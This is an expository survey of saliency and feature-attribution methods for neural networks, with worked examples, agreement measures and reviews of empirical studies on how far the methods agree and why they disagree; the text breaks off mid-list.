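# Saliency Methods for Neural Networks: Agreement, Nonlinear Effects and Faithfulness

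## What is a saliency map, and what does it mean for one to be faithful?

A saliency map is a list of scores for how much each part of an input matters to one output of a machine-learning model. Researchers also call this list an attribution. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and the scores appear as a heatmap laid over the picture. For a text model, the parts are words or pieces of words, and for a model that reads tables, they are columns. Researchers mainly use saliency maps to find out what a trained neural network relies on. For example, a map can help show whether a network that grades eye disease responds to lesions in the retina or to something else in the photograph.

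Gradient saliency for deep image classifiers goes back to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman's *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They approximated a class's score near a given image with a linear function and used the size of each pixel's weight as its saliency. They credited a similar technique to David Baehrens and colleagues, who had applied it to Bayesian classification in 2010.

We write f for the model and x = (x₁, …, x_d) for an input with d features. A classifier has one output for each class, so we first have to choose a single number to explain, called the model score, f(x). This is usually either the probability of one class or that class's value before the softmax, the final step that turns raw values into probabilities summing to one. Simonyan and colleagues used the pre-softmax value, since a class's probability can rise merely because the values of the other classes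 fall. The saliency map is then a vector φ = (φ₁, …, φ_d), where φᵢ is the score of feature i. Most methods give signed scores, positive for features that raise the model score and negative for features that lower it.

### The standard methods

Most of the standard methods appeared between 2013 and 2017, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, still build their survey of the field around them. The simplest is the gradient:

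φᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

This is the rate at which the model score changes as feature i changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. One backward pass through the network gives all d values. Work on images often drops the sign. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value, and for colour images they used the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels.

Gradient×Input multiplies each gradient by the feature's own value, φᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. The maps tend to look sharper, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) warned that some of the sharpness may come from the picture itself. They also pointed out that a pixel with value zero never shows up in the map. If black is zero, the map for a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background leaves the ball blank.

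Their own method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the input n times and averages the gradients:

φᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f(x + εₖ)/∂xᵢ, where each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ

Smilkov and colleagues proposed SmoothGrad because gradients can change sharply between nearly identical images. They followed one pixel's derivatives along a short path between two images that look the same to a person, and the derivatives varied widely. The maps looked best with noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the pixel range and changed little beyond 50 samples. Sarpong and Commey write SmoothGrad with absolute values inside the average, which makes it a different quantity. Gradients of +1 and −1 average to 0 under the original formula and to 1 under theirs.

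Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires a baseline x′, meaning a reference input such as an all-black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice a sum over 20 to 300 points on the line replaces the integral.

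Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also works backwards through the network, but it uses a sharing rule instead of the derivative. It divides the model's output score among the units one layer down, in proportion to what each of them fed into the unit above, and repeats this until it reaches the input. DeepLIFT, described in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), applies a similar idea to differences from a baseline. It runs both the input and the baseline through the network, records the activation of every unit, and divides the difference between the two model scores according to how much each activation changed.

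*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a coarser map for convolutional networks, whose layers produce stacks of small images called feature maps. The method weights the feature maps of the last convolutional layer using the gradients that flow into that layer, and the result highlights regions of the picture instead of single pixels.

Occlusion needs no gradients at all. It replaces one feature with its baseline value and records the drop:

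φᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to x′ᵢ)

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered portions of an image and observed how the classifier's output changed. This method requires running the network once for every feature or patch.

LIME, the work of Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a small linear model to the large one. It switches random subsets of the input's words or image patches off, runs the network on each altered input z, and looks for weights w that minimise

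Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)²

Here z′ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts are still on, and π(z) gives more influence to altered inputs that stay close to the original. The weights are the scores, and a cap on how many can be non-zero keeps the explanation short.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, note how much the model score changes when feature i arrives, and average over all possible orders. Written over sets S of already revealed features, that average is

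φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where v(S) is the model score when only the features in S are known. A network cannot normally run on half an input, so Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define v(S) as the score one would expect given those features. Estimating that expectation takes further assumptions, such as independent features. The sum also runs over a number of sets that doubles with each added feature, which is why practical versions sample.

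### A linear model, worked by hand

Suppose a model computes f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + x₂. Its score is 7 at the input x = (1, 4) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

| Method | Calculation | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | the two coefficients | 3 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad | average of a constant gradient | 3 | 1 |
| Gradient×Input | 1·3 and 4·1 | 3 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | distances of 1 and 4, times a constant gradient | 3 | 4 |
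| LRP | 7 divided in the proportion 3 : 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | changes of 1 and 4, times the coefficients | 3 | 4 |
| Occlusion | 7 − 4 and 7 − 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Shapley values | x₁ adds 3 and x₂ adds 4, whichever comes first | 3 | 4 |

LIME can give either answer, depending on how it perturbs the input. It gives (3, 4) when it switches features between their actual value and zero. A variant called C-LIME instead adds small random noise to the raw values, and its weights are the slopes, (3, 1). Grad-CAM doesn't apply here because the model has no convolutional layer.

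So the methods rank different features first even for a linear model, where every calculation is exact. The gradient measures slope, and one more unit of x₁ raises the score three times as much as one more unit of x₂. The other scores measure amounts, and x₂ contributes 4 of the 7 points because its value is larger. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the same difference with an investment example. Suppose capital in ten years is 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second, and someone puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. An investor deciding where to put the next dollar needs the slopes, and the second investment has the higher one. Explaining the final $115,000 requires the amounts, of which $105,000 came from the first investment. (The paper gives the amount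 from the second as $1,000, but it should be $10,000.) Ancona and colleagues call slope-like scores local and amount-like scores global, though both describe a single input.

Researchers disagree about whether importance, even in a linear model, should mean the size of the weight or the weight times the input value. Simonyan and colleagues thought it easy to see that the size of the weight defines it. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, hold that an ideal method's scores should be proportional to weight times value. Smilkov and colleagues saw a case for each and printed their maps both ways. The word "importance" is too loose to settle the question, so even a correctly computed map is hard to read without a statement of what its numbers measure.

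Ancona and colleagues proved that five of the methods that measure amounts are equivalent on a linear model: Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and a common form of LRP. They saw the same agreement in practice with a very shallow network that classified film reviews, where each word contributed almost independently of its context.

### Baselines and completeness

The scores (3, 4) add up to 7, which is the model score at the input minus the model score at the baseline. This property is completeness:

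φ₁ + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

The gradient's scores add up to 4, which does not equal the change in the model score from the baseline to the input. Integrated Gradients produces scores that add up to this change for practically any network. Each small step along the straight line from the baseline to the input changes the model score by the sum over features of gradient times distance. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, these changes add up to the total change in the score. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking the sum after every computation and taking more steps if it is off.

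Completeness gives attributions the same unit as the model's score, so an attribution of 4 stands for four points of that score. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions". This is useful when someone uses the score itself as a quantity, and Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that sets insurance premiums from credit data. But completeness constrains only the total, so a complete map can still divide the credit wrongly among the inputs. In the worked example, (7, 0), (0, 7) and (−93, 100) are also complete.

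Attribution scores also depend on the baseline. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (0, 3) while the model and input stay the same, the model's score at the baseline is 3, the difference to explain is 4, and Integrated Gradients divides it as (3, 1). The top feature changes from x₂ to x₁ because x₂ counts only for the one unit by which it exceeds the baseline. SHAP scores depend on the baseline too. For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to wᵢ · (xᵢ − average of xᵢ), so a feature with a large weight gets a score near zero if its value is close to average. In a simulation by Koenen and Wright, one feature with an average value of 2 and a true weight of 1 contributed about 2 on average against a zero baseline, but its scores centred on zero when the baseline was the average input.

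Sundararajan and colleagues argue that when people assign credit or blame to a cause, they always have its absence in mind, and the baseline represents that absence. They suggest using an input that carries no signal and has a score close to zero. For images this can be a black image, and for text it can be a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding, the list of numbers the network uses to represent the word. The zero vector is not a valid text, but they report that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small vectors. For networks that read DNA, Shrikumar and colleagues used the background frequencies of the four letters, or shuffled copies of the sequence, and they recommend asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" Gradient×Input also has a baseline, although its formula does not show one. That baseline is always zero, which is why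 the black ball is missing.

### Three meanings of "linear"

Much confusion in this literature comes from the word "linear", which authors use for properties that have little to do with each other.

A saliency map often describes a linear stand-in for the model near one input. A tangent is such a stand-in at a single point, while LIME fits a small model over many altered copies of the input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) showed in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that eight popular methods amount to fitting such a stand-in, among them the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP, a regression-based way of estimating SHAP scores. The eight differ in the neighbourhood over which they fit and in how they measure misfit. The plain gradient, for instance, is what SmoothGrad becomes when its neighbourhood shrinks to a point. Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT fall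 outside this scheme. The eight methods give linear explanations in the sense that they describe the model around the input with one fixed weight per feature. If the model is highly nonlinear even there, no set of weights can describe it well, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged about LIME.

Elsewhere "linear" means that the scores add up over features. Lundberg and Lee group many methods together because each implies a formula of the form

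g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + … + φ_d z′_d

where each z′ᵢ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. This formula is linear in the on/off switches, and it puts no limit on how f depends on the feature values. Take f(x) = x² at x = 3 with baseline 0. Integrated Gradients gives 9, exactly the change in the model score. The gradient gives 6, the slope of the tangent. Completeness holds to the last digit for a function that is curved everywhere.

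Then there is the linearity axiom, which concerns combinations of models. For two models f₁ and f₂ and two numbers a and b, it requires

φ(a·f₁ + b·f₂) = a·φ(f₁) + b·φ(f₂)

*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) motivates the linearity axiom with ensembles, in which several models vote and the attribution for the weighted vote should be the weighted sum of the models' attributions. Signed gradients satisfy the axiom because the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, although they fail completeness. Absolute gradients violate it. For example, the models f₁ = x and f₂ = −x sum to a constant with gradient 0, but their absolute gradients sum to 2. The axiom does not require either model to be linear, so a proof that a method satisfies it does not show whether one weight per feature describes a given network well.

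### Faithfulness, plausibility and agreement

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adopts this definition of faithfulness and still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem. Researchers cannot observe a model's reasoning directly, so they use proxies that rest on different assumptions, and the results can vary across tasks and models.

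A list of d numbers may be too little to describe a model's "reasoning process". A more modest standard is that the map accurately describes the model's behaviour, meaning how the model score changes as features change. The two standards differ when two networks compute exactly the same function by different internal steps. Sundararajan and colleagues insist that both networks should get the same map, and they built a pair of such networks for which LRP and DeepLIFT give different maps. That difference is an error under the behavioural standard, but someone who wants a picture of the internal computation might find it informative. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the literature avoids the issue by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They also found that heatmaps rely on the assumption that the parts of an input contribute independently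 of each other, an assumption they declined to endorse.

Under the behavioural standard, whether an explanation is faithful depends on what it is taken to claim. In the worked example, (3, 1) is faithful as a list of slopes but wrong as a list of contributions. Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Ribeiro and colleagues observed that an explanation can hardly be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they settled for one that matches the model near the input. Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". They want measures of how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs, because a counterexample can be found for any method.

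A map's plausibility does not show whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted words more convincing, so they would trust correct predictions more often and perform better at their task, even though the highlights have no connection with how the model reached its predictions. This is dangerous when the stakes are high. A judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about reoffending is worse off than one who has no explanation. People cannot fix this by judging explanations more carefully, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation.

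The reverse case, an explanation that looks wrong but is faithful, is just as common and more useful. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right on 94 per cent of held-out posts. LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on either subject. But the explanation fits the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A method tuned to produce sensible-looking maps would have hidden the classifier's reliance on such words. The same worry applies to the original case for SmoothGrad, in which Smilkov and colleagues looked at about 200 images and judged which maps were more coherent. They had no ground truth to compare with, and they conceded that the scattered pixels in a raw gradient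 map might accurately show what the network uses.

Agreement is how similar two methods' scores are for the same model and input. Faithful maps can disagree, as (3, 1) and (3, 4) do, and maps that agree can be unfaithful. Many networks use only rectified linear units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Ancona and colleagues proved that the common form of LRP and Gradient×Input are the same calculation for these networks. Their maps therefore match on every input, including any on which both are misleading, so the second map adds no evidence to the first. Agreement is also independent of plausibility. Two maps can both cover the dog in a photograph but rank its pixels quite differently, and two speckled maps that would convince nobody can be identical.

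## How far do saliency methods agree in practice?

Two saliency maps of the same prediction can rank the features similarly but give one feature opposite signs, so an agreement score means little unless we know what was compared. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) chose what to compare by asking people who use saliency methods at work.

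They interviewed 25 data scientists at three American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The set of top features, usually the top 5 to 10, was the most critical information for 21 of them. Nineteen cared about the signs of those features, 18 cared about their order, and 16 checked the relative order of particular features, such as salary and credit score in a loan decision. Almost nobody compared the scores themselves, and all but one thought that scores from different methods are not comparable, since LIME produces regression coefficients and SHAP produces shares of the model score.

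### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, all of which rise with agreement. Four of them look only at the k features with the largest absolute scores in each map. The other two, rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, compare the order of all the features, or of a set that the user picks. Take two maps of five features, with k = 3:

A = (0.50, −0.30, 0.20, 0.05, 0.01)

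B = (0.40, 0.10, 0.30, −0.20, 0.02)

By absolute size, the order of the features is 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 in A and 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 in B. The top three are 1, 2 and 3 in A, and 1, 3 and 4 in B.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | features in both top-k sets, divided by k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | features in both sets with the same rank, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | features in both sets with the same sign, divided by k | 2/3 |
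| Signed rank agreement | features in both sets with the same rank and sign, divided by k | 1/3 |
| Rank correlation (Spearman) | 1 − 6 · Σ(rank in A − rank in B)² / (d(d² − 1)) | 1 − 36/120 = 0.7 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | pairs of features in the same order in both maps, divided by all pairs | 8/10 = 0.8 |

So the same two maps score anywhere from 0.33 to 0.8. Features 2 and 4 have opposite signs in A and B, but sign agreement does not reflect this because neither feature is in both top-three sets. The 0.7 and 0.8 come from ranking by absolute size. If we rank by signed value instead, so that −0.30 comes last in A, they become 0.6 and 0.7.

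Two unrelated rankings would score, on average, k/d on feature agreement, 1/d on rank agreement, 0.5 on pairwise rank agreement and 0 on rank correlation. In the example, k/d is 0.6, so a feature agreement of 0.67 is barely better than chance.

Near-ties cause a different problem. Consider C = (0.90, 0.04, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01) and D = (0.90, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04). The two heatmaps would look almost the same, because feature 1 has nearly all the attribution in both. But the four small scores are in reverse order, so the rank correlation is 0, pairwise rank agreement is 0.4, and the top-three sets have only one feature in common. Pearson's correlation, which compares the scores instead of the ranks, is 0.998. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) recommends it for this reason, though here it depends almost entirely on feature 1 and would stay near 1 whatever the order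 of the other four.

Requiring ranks to match exactly is also strict. Krishna and colleagues tried a softer measure, weighted rank agreement, which gives partial credit when a feature is a place or two off. For A and B it is 5/9, compared with 1/3 for plain rank agreement. They found somewhat more agreement under the softer measures, so part of the disagreement they reported comes from how strict the measures are.

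### Tables, news text and images

Krishna and colleagues compared six methods: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. They used four datasets:

- COMPAS, with seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label of low or high risk of reoffending
- German Credit, with twenty features for each of 1,000 loan applicants
- AG News, with 127,600 sentences from news articles on four topics
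- ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, for which they computed the maps on 1,449 pictures from a separate collection, PASCAL VOC

For the two tabular datasets, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a neural network with three hidden layers, a random forest and a gradient-boosted tree model. The tree models have no gradients, so only LIME and KernelSHAP could be applied to them. The text model was an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, and the image model was ResNet-18, a convolutional network. For the methods that sample, the researchers either increased the number of samples until the maps stopped changing much or used well over the number usually recommended. Sampling noise is therefore unlikely to explain much of what they found.

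On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient×Input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Pairs with one method from each group, such as the gradient and Integrated Gradients, agreed much less. This pattern held across measures, values of k and both models that have gradients, including the logistic regression. The same split between slopes and amounts appeared in the hand-worked linear model.

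Agreement on individual cases can be much worse than the average. For the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation on some defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Feature agreement looked better, but Krishna and colleagues computed it on the top five of only seven features. Any two such sets of five share at least three features, so the measure cannot fall below 0.6, and unrelated rankings would average 0.71.

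Agreement was lower on news text. For the top 11 words (k = 11), about a quarter of an average sentence, rank agreement was under 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Unrelated rankings of a sentence that long would average about 0.02, so the methods agreed more than chance would predict. But the word one method ranks fourth is usually not the word another ranks fourth. The gradient-based methods agreed more with each other, with a feature agreement of 0.61 between the gradient and Gradient×Input. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, and KernelSHAP's was 0.113.

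The image results include both extremes of agreement. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole regions, taken from the outlines supplied with the PASCAL VOC images, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Even their signed rank agreement, the strictest of the six measures, was 0.82. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad scored single pixels, and their rank correlation was 0.001.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may vary with how finely the image is divided. That is plausible, but their comparison changes the methods as well as the features. LIME and KernelSHAP work similarly, so one would expect them to agree. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed even on tables with seven columns. Summing the pixel scores from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad within each region, then comparing the totals, would help separate the effect of the features from that of the methods.

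### What people do when the maps disagree

In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting maps to 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Twelve of the 25 had also taken part in the interviews. Each person saw five pairs of bar charts, and each pair showed how two methods scored the seven features behind one COMPAS prediction. In 68 per cent of the answers, participants judged that the two charts mostly or completely disagreed. The researchers hand-picked the examples, so this figure doesn't estimate how often methods disagree. Their selection criterion is also unclear, because the main text gives it as high disagreement, while an appendix gives it as the highest rank correlation, which would mean high agreement.

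When KernelSHAP was one of two disagreeing methods, participants relied on it 66.7 per cent of the time, compared with 7.0 per cent for Gradient×Input. In 38 per cent of cases, they picked neither method and answered that it depends. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned a method's theory or how recent its paper was. Another third were that one chart fitted their intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility. A further 23 per cent were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

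Fourteen participants had encountered disagreement between methods in their own work. Seven resolved it with personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to resolve it, and two used a measure such as fidelity to the model. The headline claim that 86 per cent of practitioners rely on ad hoc heuristics or are unsure what to do is based on 12 of these 14 people.

### Transformers and language models

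The news classifier was an LSTM, a design largely replaced by transformers, the networks behind today's language models. *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), an early comparison of the two designs, found far less agreement on the transformer. It applied LIME, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and two versions of SHAP to an LSTM that reads in both directions and to DistilBERT, a small transformer. It used 500 test examples from each of five datasets, two for judging whether a film review is positive and three for judging how two sentences relate.

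They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of feature pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the number they put in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, τ equals twice the pairwise rank agreement minus one, so A and B above have a τ of 0.6. τ averaged 0.43 across methods for the LSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT. This means that, on average, two methods put about 71 per cent of word pairs in the same order for the LSTM and 55 per cent for DistilBERT, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

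Agreement fell most on short film reviews, where τ between Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT was 0.87 for the LSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT. The two versions of SHAP, one built on Integrated Gradients and the other on DeepLIFT, had an average τ of only 0.28 over both models, so readers can't tell from "we used SHAP" which map was computed. Near-ties account for only some of this disagreement. When Jukić and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with DeepLIFT on DistilBERT and short film reviews, Pearson's correlation was still only 0.20.

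Measurements from 2025 and 2026 cover newer models but are harder to combine because researchers compare different things. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports the weakest agreement among them, using Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A model answered a multiple-choice question and then wrote five explanations of its answer. The researchers computed a saliency map for the answer and one for each explanation, and scored each explanation by how well its map matched the answer's. They did this with both LIME and a version of Integrated Gradients, then checked whether the two methods ranked the five explanations alike.

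Over 10,880 questions, LIME and Integrated Gradients picked the same best explanation out of five about 20 per cent of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60 per cent. Picking at random would give the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. When they trained models to write explanations that scored better under one method, scores under the other mostly did not improve. These tests of agreement are indirect, since they compare explanations and not words, but on this evidence, knowing which explanation LIME ranks highest is almost no help in predicting which one Integrated Gradients ranks highest.

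*A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger agreement for some categories of text. The study used DeBERTa-v3, a transformer with about 400 million parameters, to sort 5,000 medical abstracts into five categories. The researchers compared the top 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) from SHAP, LIME, occlusion, Gradient×Input and a method that multiplies the model's attention weights by their gradients. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. It runs lower than feature agreement, so for A and B it is 2/4 rather than 2/3. The methods agreed strongly in clear-cut categories such as cancers and heart disease, and much less in a catch-all category of general conditions. The Jaccard index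 ignores order, so strong agreement here means only that the methods picked out many of the same tokens.

Some researchers now score units inside a language model instead of words. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once. Pairwise rank correlations among SHAP, Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. The weights of a small classifier trained on the same features, which could also be read as importance scores, had a correlation of at most 0.04 with any of the three.

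Saliency methods can agree closely outside language tasks. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP when they rank whole sensor channels by overall importance in a network that detects brief awakenings during sleep. These rankings average over many predictions, which can hide disagreement about individual predictions.

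However, even overall rankings can differ at the top. For credit-risk models, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) finds that SHAP and LIME share 8 of their top 10 features, and that their orderings of those eight correlate with a τ of 0.43. With only eight features, that correlation could easily be due to chance. LIME ranks owning a home first, while SHAP ranks it eleventh, so a bank that has to give an applicant the main reason for a refusal would want to know which ranking to use.

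Any comparison that involves sampling also needs repeated runs of each method on the same input, because otherwise one could mistake sampling noise for a disagreement between methods. SHAP scores vary from run to run, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that the choice of measure can reveal or hide this variation. Two runs can produce scores that are numerically close but have different top features.

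### What raises disagreement

Saliency methods seem to agree less when there are more features, but much of this drop comes from how agreement is measured. Krishna and colleagues found lower rank agreement on German Credit, which has twenty features, than on COMPAS, which has seven. The rank agreement expected by chance also falls, from 1/7 to 1/20. Chance levels for rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement don't depend on the number of features, and these measures showed no drastic change on tables with up to 128 columns, except that LIME and KernelSHAP correlated much less with the other methods on the 128-column table.

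The evidence on model complexity is more consistent. On both tabular datasets, disagreement was as strong or stronger for the neural network than for the logistic regression. Neely and colleagues found a much larger gap between two text models. The methods agreed less on DistilBERT than on the LSTM, even though DistilBERT was more accurate on all five datasets. However, the two networks differ in more than complexity. For example, DistilBERT splits rare words into pieces, which changes the features. The methods also agreed less when the task was to judge pairs of sentences rather than single reviews, especially for the LSTM.

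It is unclear whether saliency methods agree more when the model is confident. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues report that agreement follows predictive performance, but their evidence comes largely from one general category. DeBERTa-v3 correctly classified 6 per cent of the abstracts in that category, compared with 74 to 86 per cent in each of the four specific ones. The general category also differs from the others in vocabulary, which could explain the difference in agreement. Jukić and colleagues found the reverse on older models, with lower agreement on easy-to-learn examples than on ambiguous ones.

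## Why do methods disagree about the same prediction?

Strict agreement measures and sampling noise explain some of the disagreement between saliency maps, but a more basic cause is that the methods compute different quantities. Han and colleagues give the most general account of how these quantities differ. They treat eight methods as ways of fitting a linear model g to the network f near the input x.

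Each method makes two choices. It needs a neighbourhood, meaning the altered inputs on which g should match f, and a loss ℓ, the formula that measures the mismatch. The saliency map is then the list of weights in the g with the lowest average loss:

g* = the linear g that minimises E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)]

Here ξ is the random draw that turns x into an altered input.

| Method | Altered inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
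| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | squared error |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | gradient matching |
| Gradient | x plus Gaussian noise, as the noise shrinks to nothing | gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | x scaled by a random factor between 0 and 1 | gradient matching |
| Gradient×Input | x scaled by a random factor between a and 1, as a approaches 1 | gradient matching |
| LIME | random features set to zero, with more weight on inputs close to x | squared error |
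| KernelSHAP | random features set to zero, with more weight on inputs that keep almost all or almost none of the features | squared error |
| Occlusion | one feature at a time set to zero | squared error |

Squared error compares the values of f and g, while gradient matching compares their slopes. SmoothGrad follows from gradient matching in two steps. A linear g has the same slopes w everywhere, so with n noisy copies of the input the loss is

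(1/n) · Σₖ ‖∇f(x + εₖ) − w‖²

The vector with the smallest average squared distance to a set of vectors is their mean. The best w is therefore the average of the n gradients, which is the SmoothGrad formula.

For Integrated Gradients, give each feature a multiplier αᵢ, so that the network receives αᵢxᵢ. By the chain rule, the model score changes with αᵢ at the rate xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Now set all the multipliers to the same random α between 0 and 1. The best weight is again a mean:

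wᵢ = xᵢ · (average over α of ∂f(αx)/∂xᵢ)

This is Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. If α stays close to 1, it becomes Gradient×Input.

In this derivation, whether a method gives slopes or amounts depends on the input to g. In the fit for Integrated Gradients, g takes the multipliers as its input, so each weight measures the effect of moving a feature from absent to fully present. Han and colleagues show that if g took the altered feature values instead, Gradient×Input would become the plain gradient, and Integrated Gradients would lose its multiplication by the input. The choice of loss matters less in at least one case, because C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which use different losses, converge to the same scores as the number of noisy copies grows.

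The framework fits gradient methods better than methods that switch features off, which share its notation more than its goal. Han and colleagues require the model f and its approximation g to take the same kind of input, and they note that LIME violates this when g takes binary inputs and f takes continuous ones. For occlusion, they fit g to the drops in the model's score instead of to f itself.

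Several well-known methods fall outside the account altogether:

- Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet change how gradients pass backwards through rectified linear units. Han and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that the resulting maps do not depend on the model.
- They put Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++ and FullGrad, which adds contributions from a network's bias terms, in the same category.
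- DeepLIFT and LRP can give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, so their maps cannot be approximations of that function alone.
- Maps of absolute gradients can never recover a negative weight.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

If f is curved, a linear fit that works in one neighbourhood will fail in another. To make this precise, Han and colleagues define the distance between f and the linear models as

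d = min over g of (max over all inputs of the loss)

Here d is the worst error of the best linear model. A no-free-lunch theorem for explanations shows that any explanation g*, however well it fits in its own neighbourhood, has a worst error of at least d in some other neighbourhood.

The proof starts with the input where g* fits worst. The error of g* there is at least d, because every linear model has a largest error of at least d. The new neighbourhood is the straight line from x to that input.

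For example, let f(x) = x² for inputs between 0 and 4. The straight line with the smallest maximum absolute error is 4x − 2, which is off by at most 2. The tangent at x = 3 is 6x − 9, which is off by only 0.01 at x = 2.9 but by 9 at x = 0.

Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood is futile. That seems right for curved models, but the theorem is weaker than its name suggests. It guarantees only that the explanation will fit the model poorly in some neighbourhood, which may include inputs nobody cares about. It also doesn't estimate how much two methods will differ on a particular network. For a linear model d is zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

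Their experiment is more informative about practice. They trained a small network to predict life expectancy from 20 facts about a country and computed maps for 100 test inputs. Then they altered the features that each map ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the map is good. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient×Input did best when those features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when Gaussian noise was added instead. In each case, the methods that did best were those whose own neighbourhoods resembled the alteration in the test.

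Even with a single feature, methods can disagree because they use different neighbourhoods of the input. For f(x) = sin x at x = π, occlusion with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 0, since the sine is 0 at both points, while the gradient is −1. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that the model score rises to 1 at x = π/2.

### When different methods give the same map

The equivalence results show which methods count as separate evidence. Ancona and colleagues rewrote LRP and DeepLIFT as ordinary backpropagation with one change. Where the usual chain rule has the derivative of a nonlinear unit, these methods have a ratio. For a unit with input z and output h(z), the factors are:

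- Gradient×Input: h′(z)
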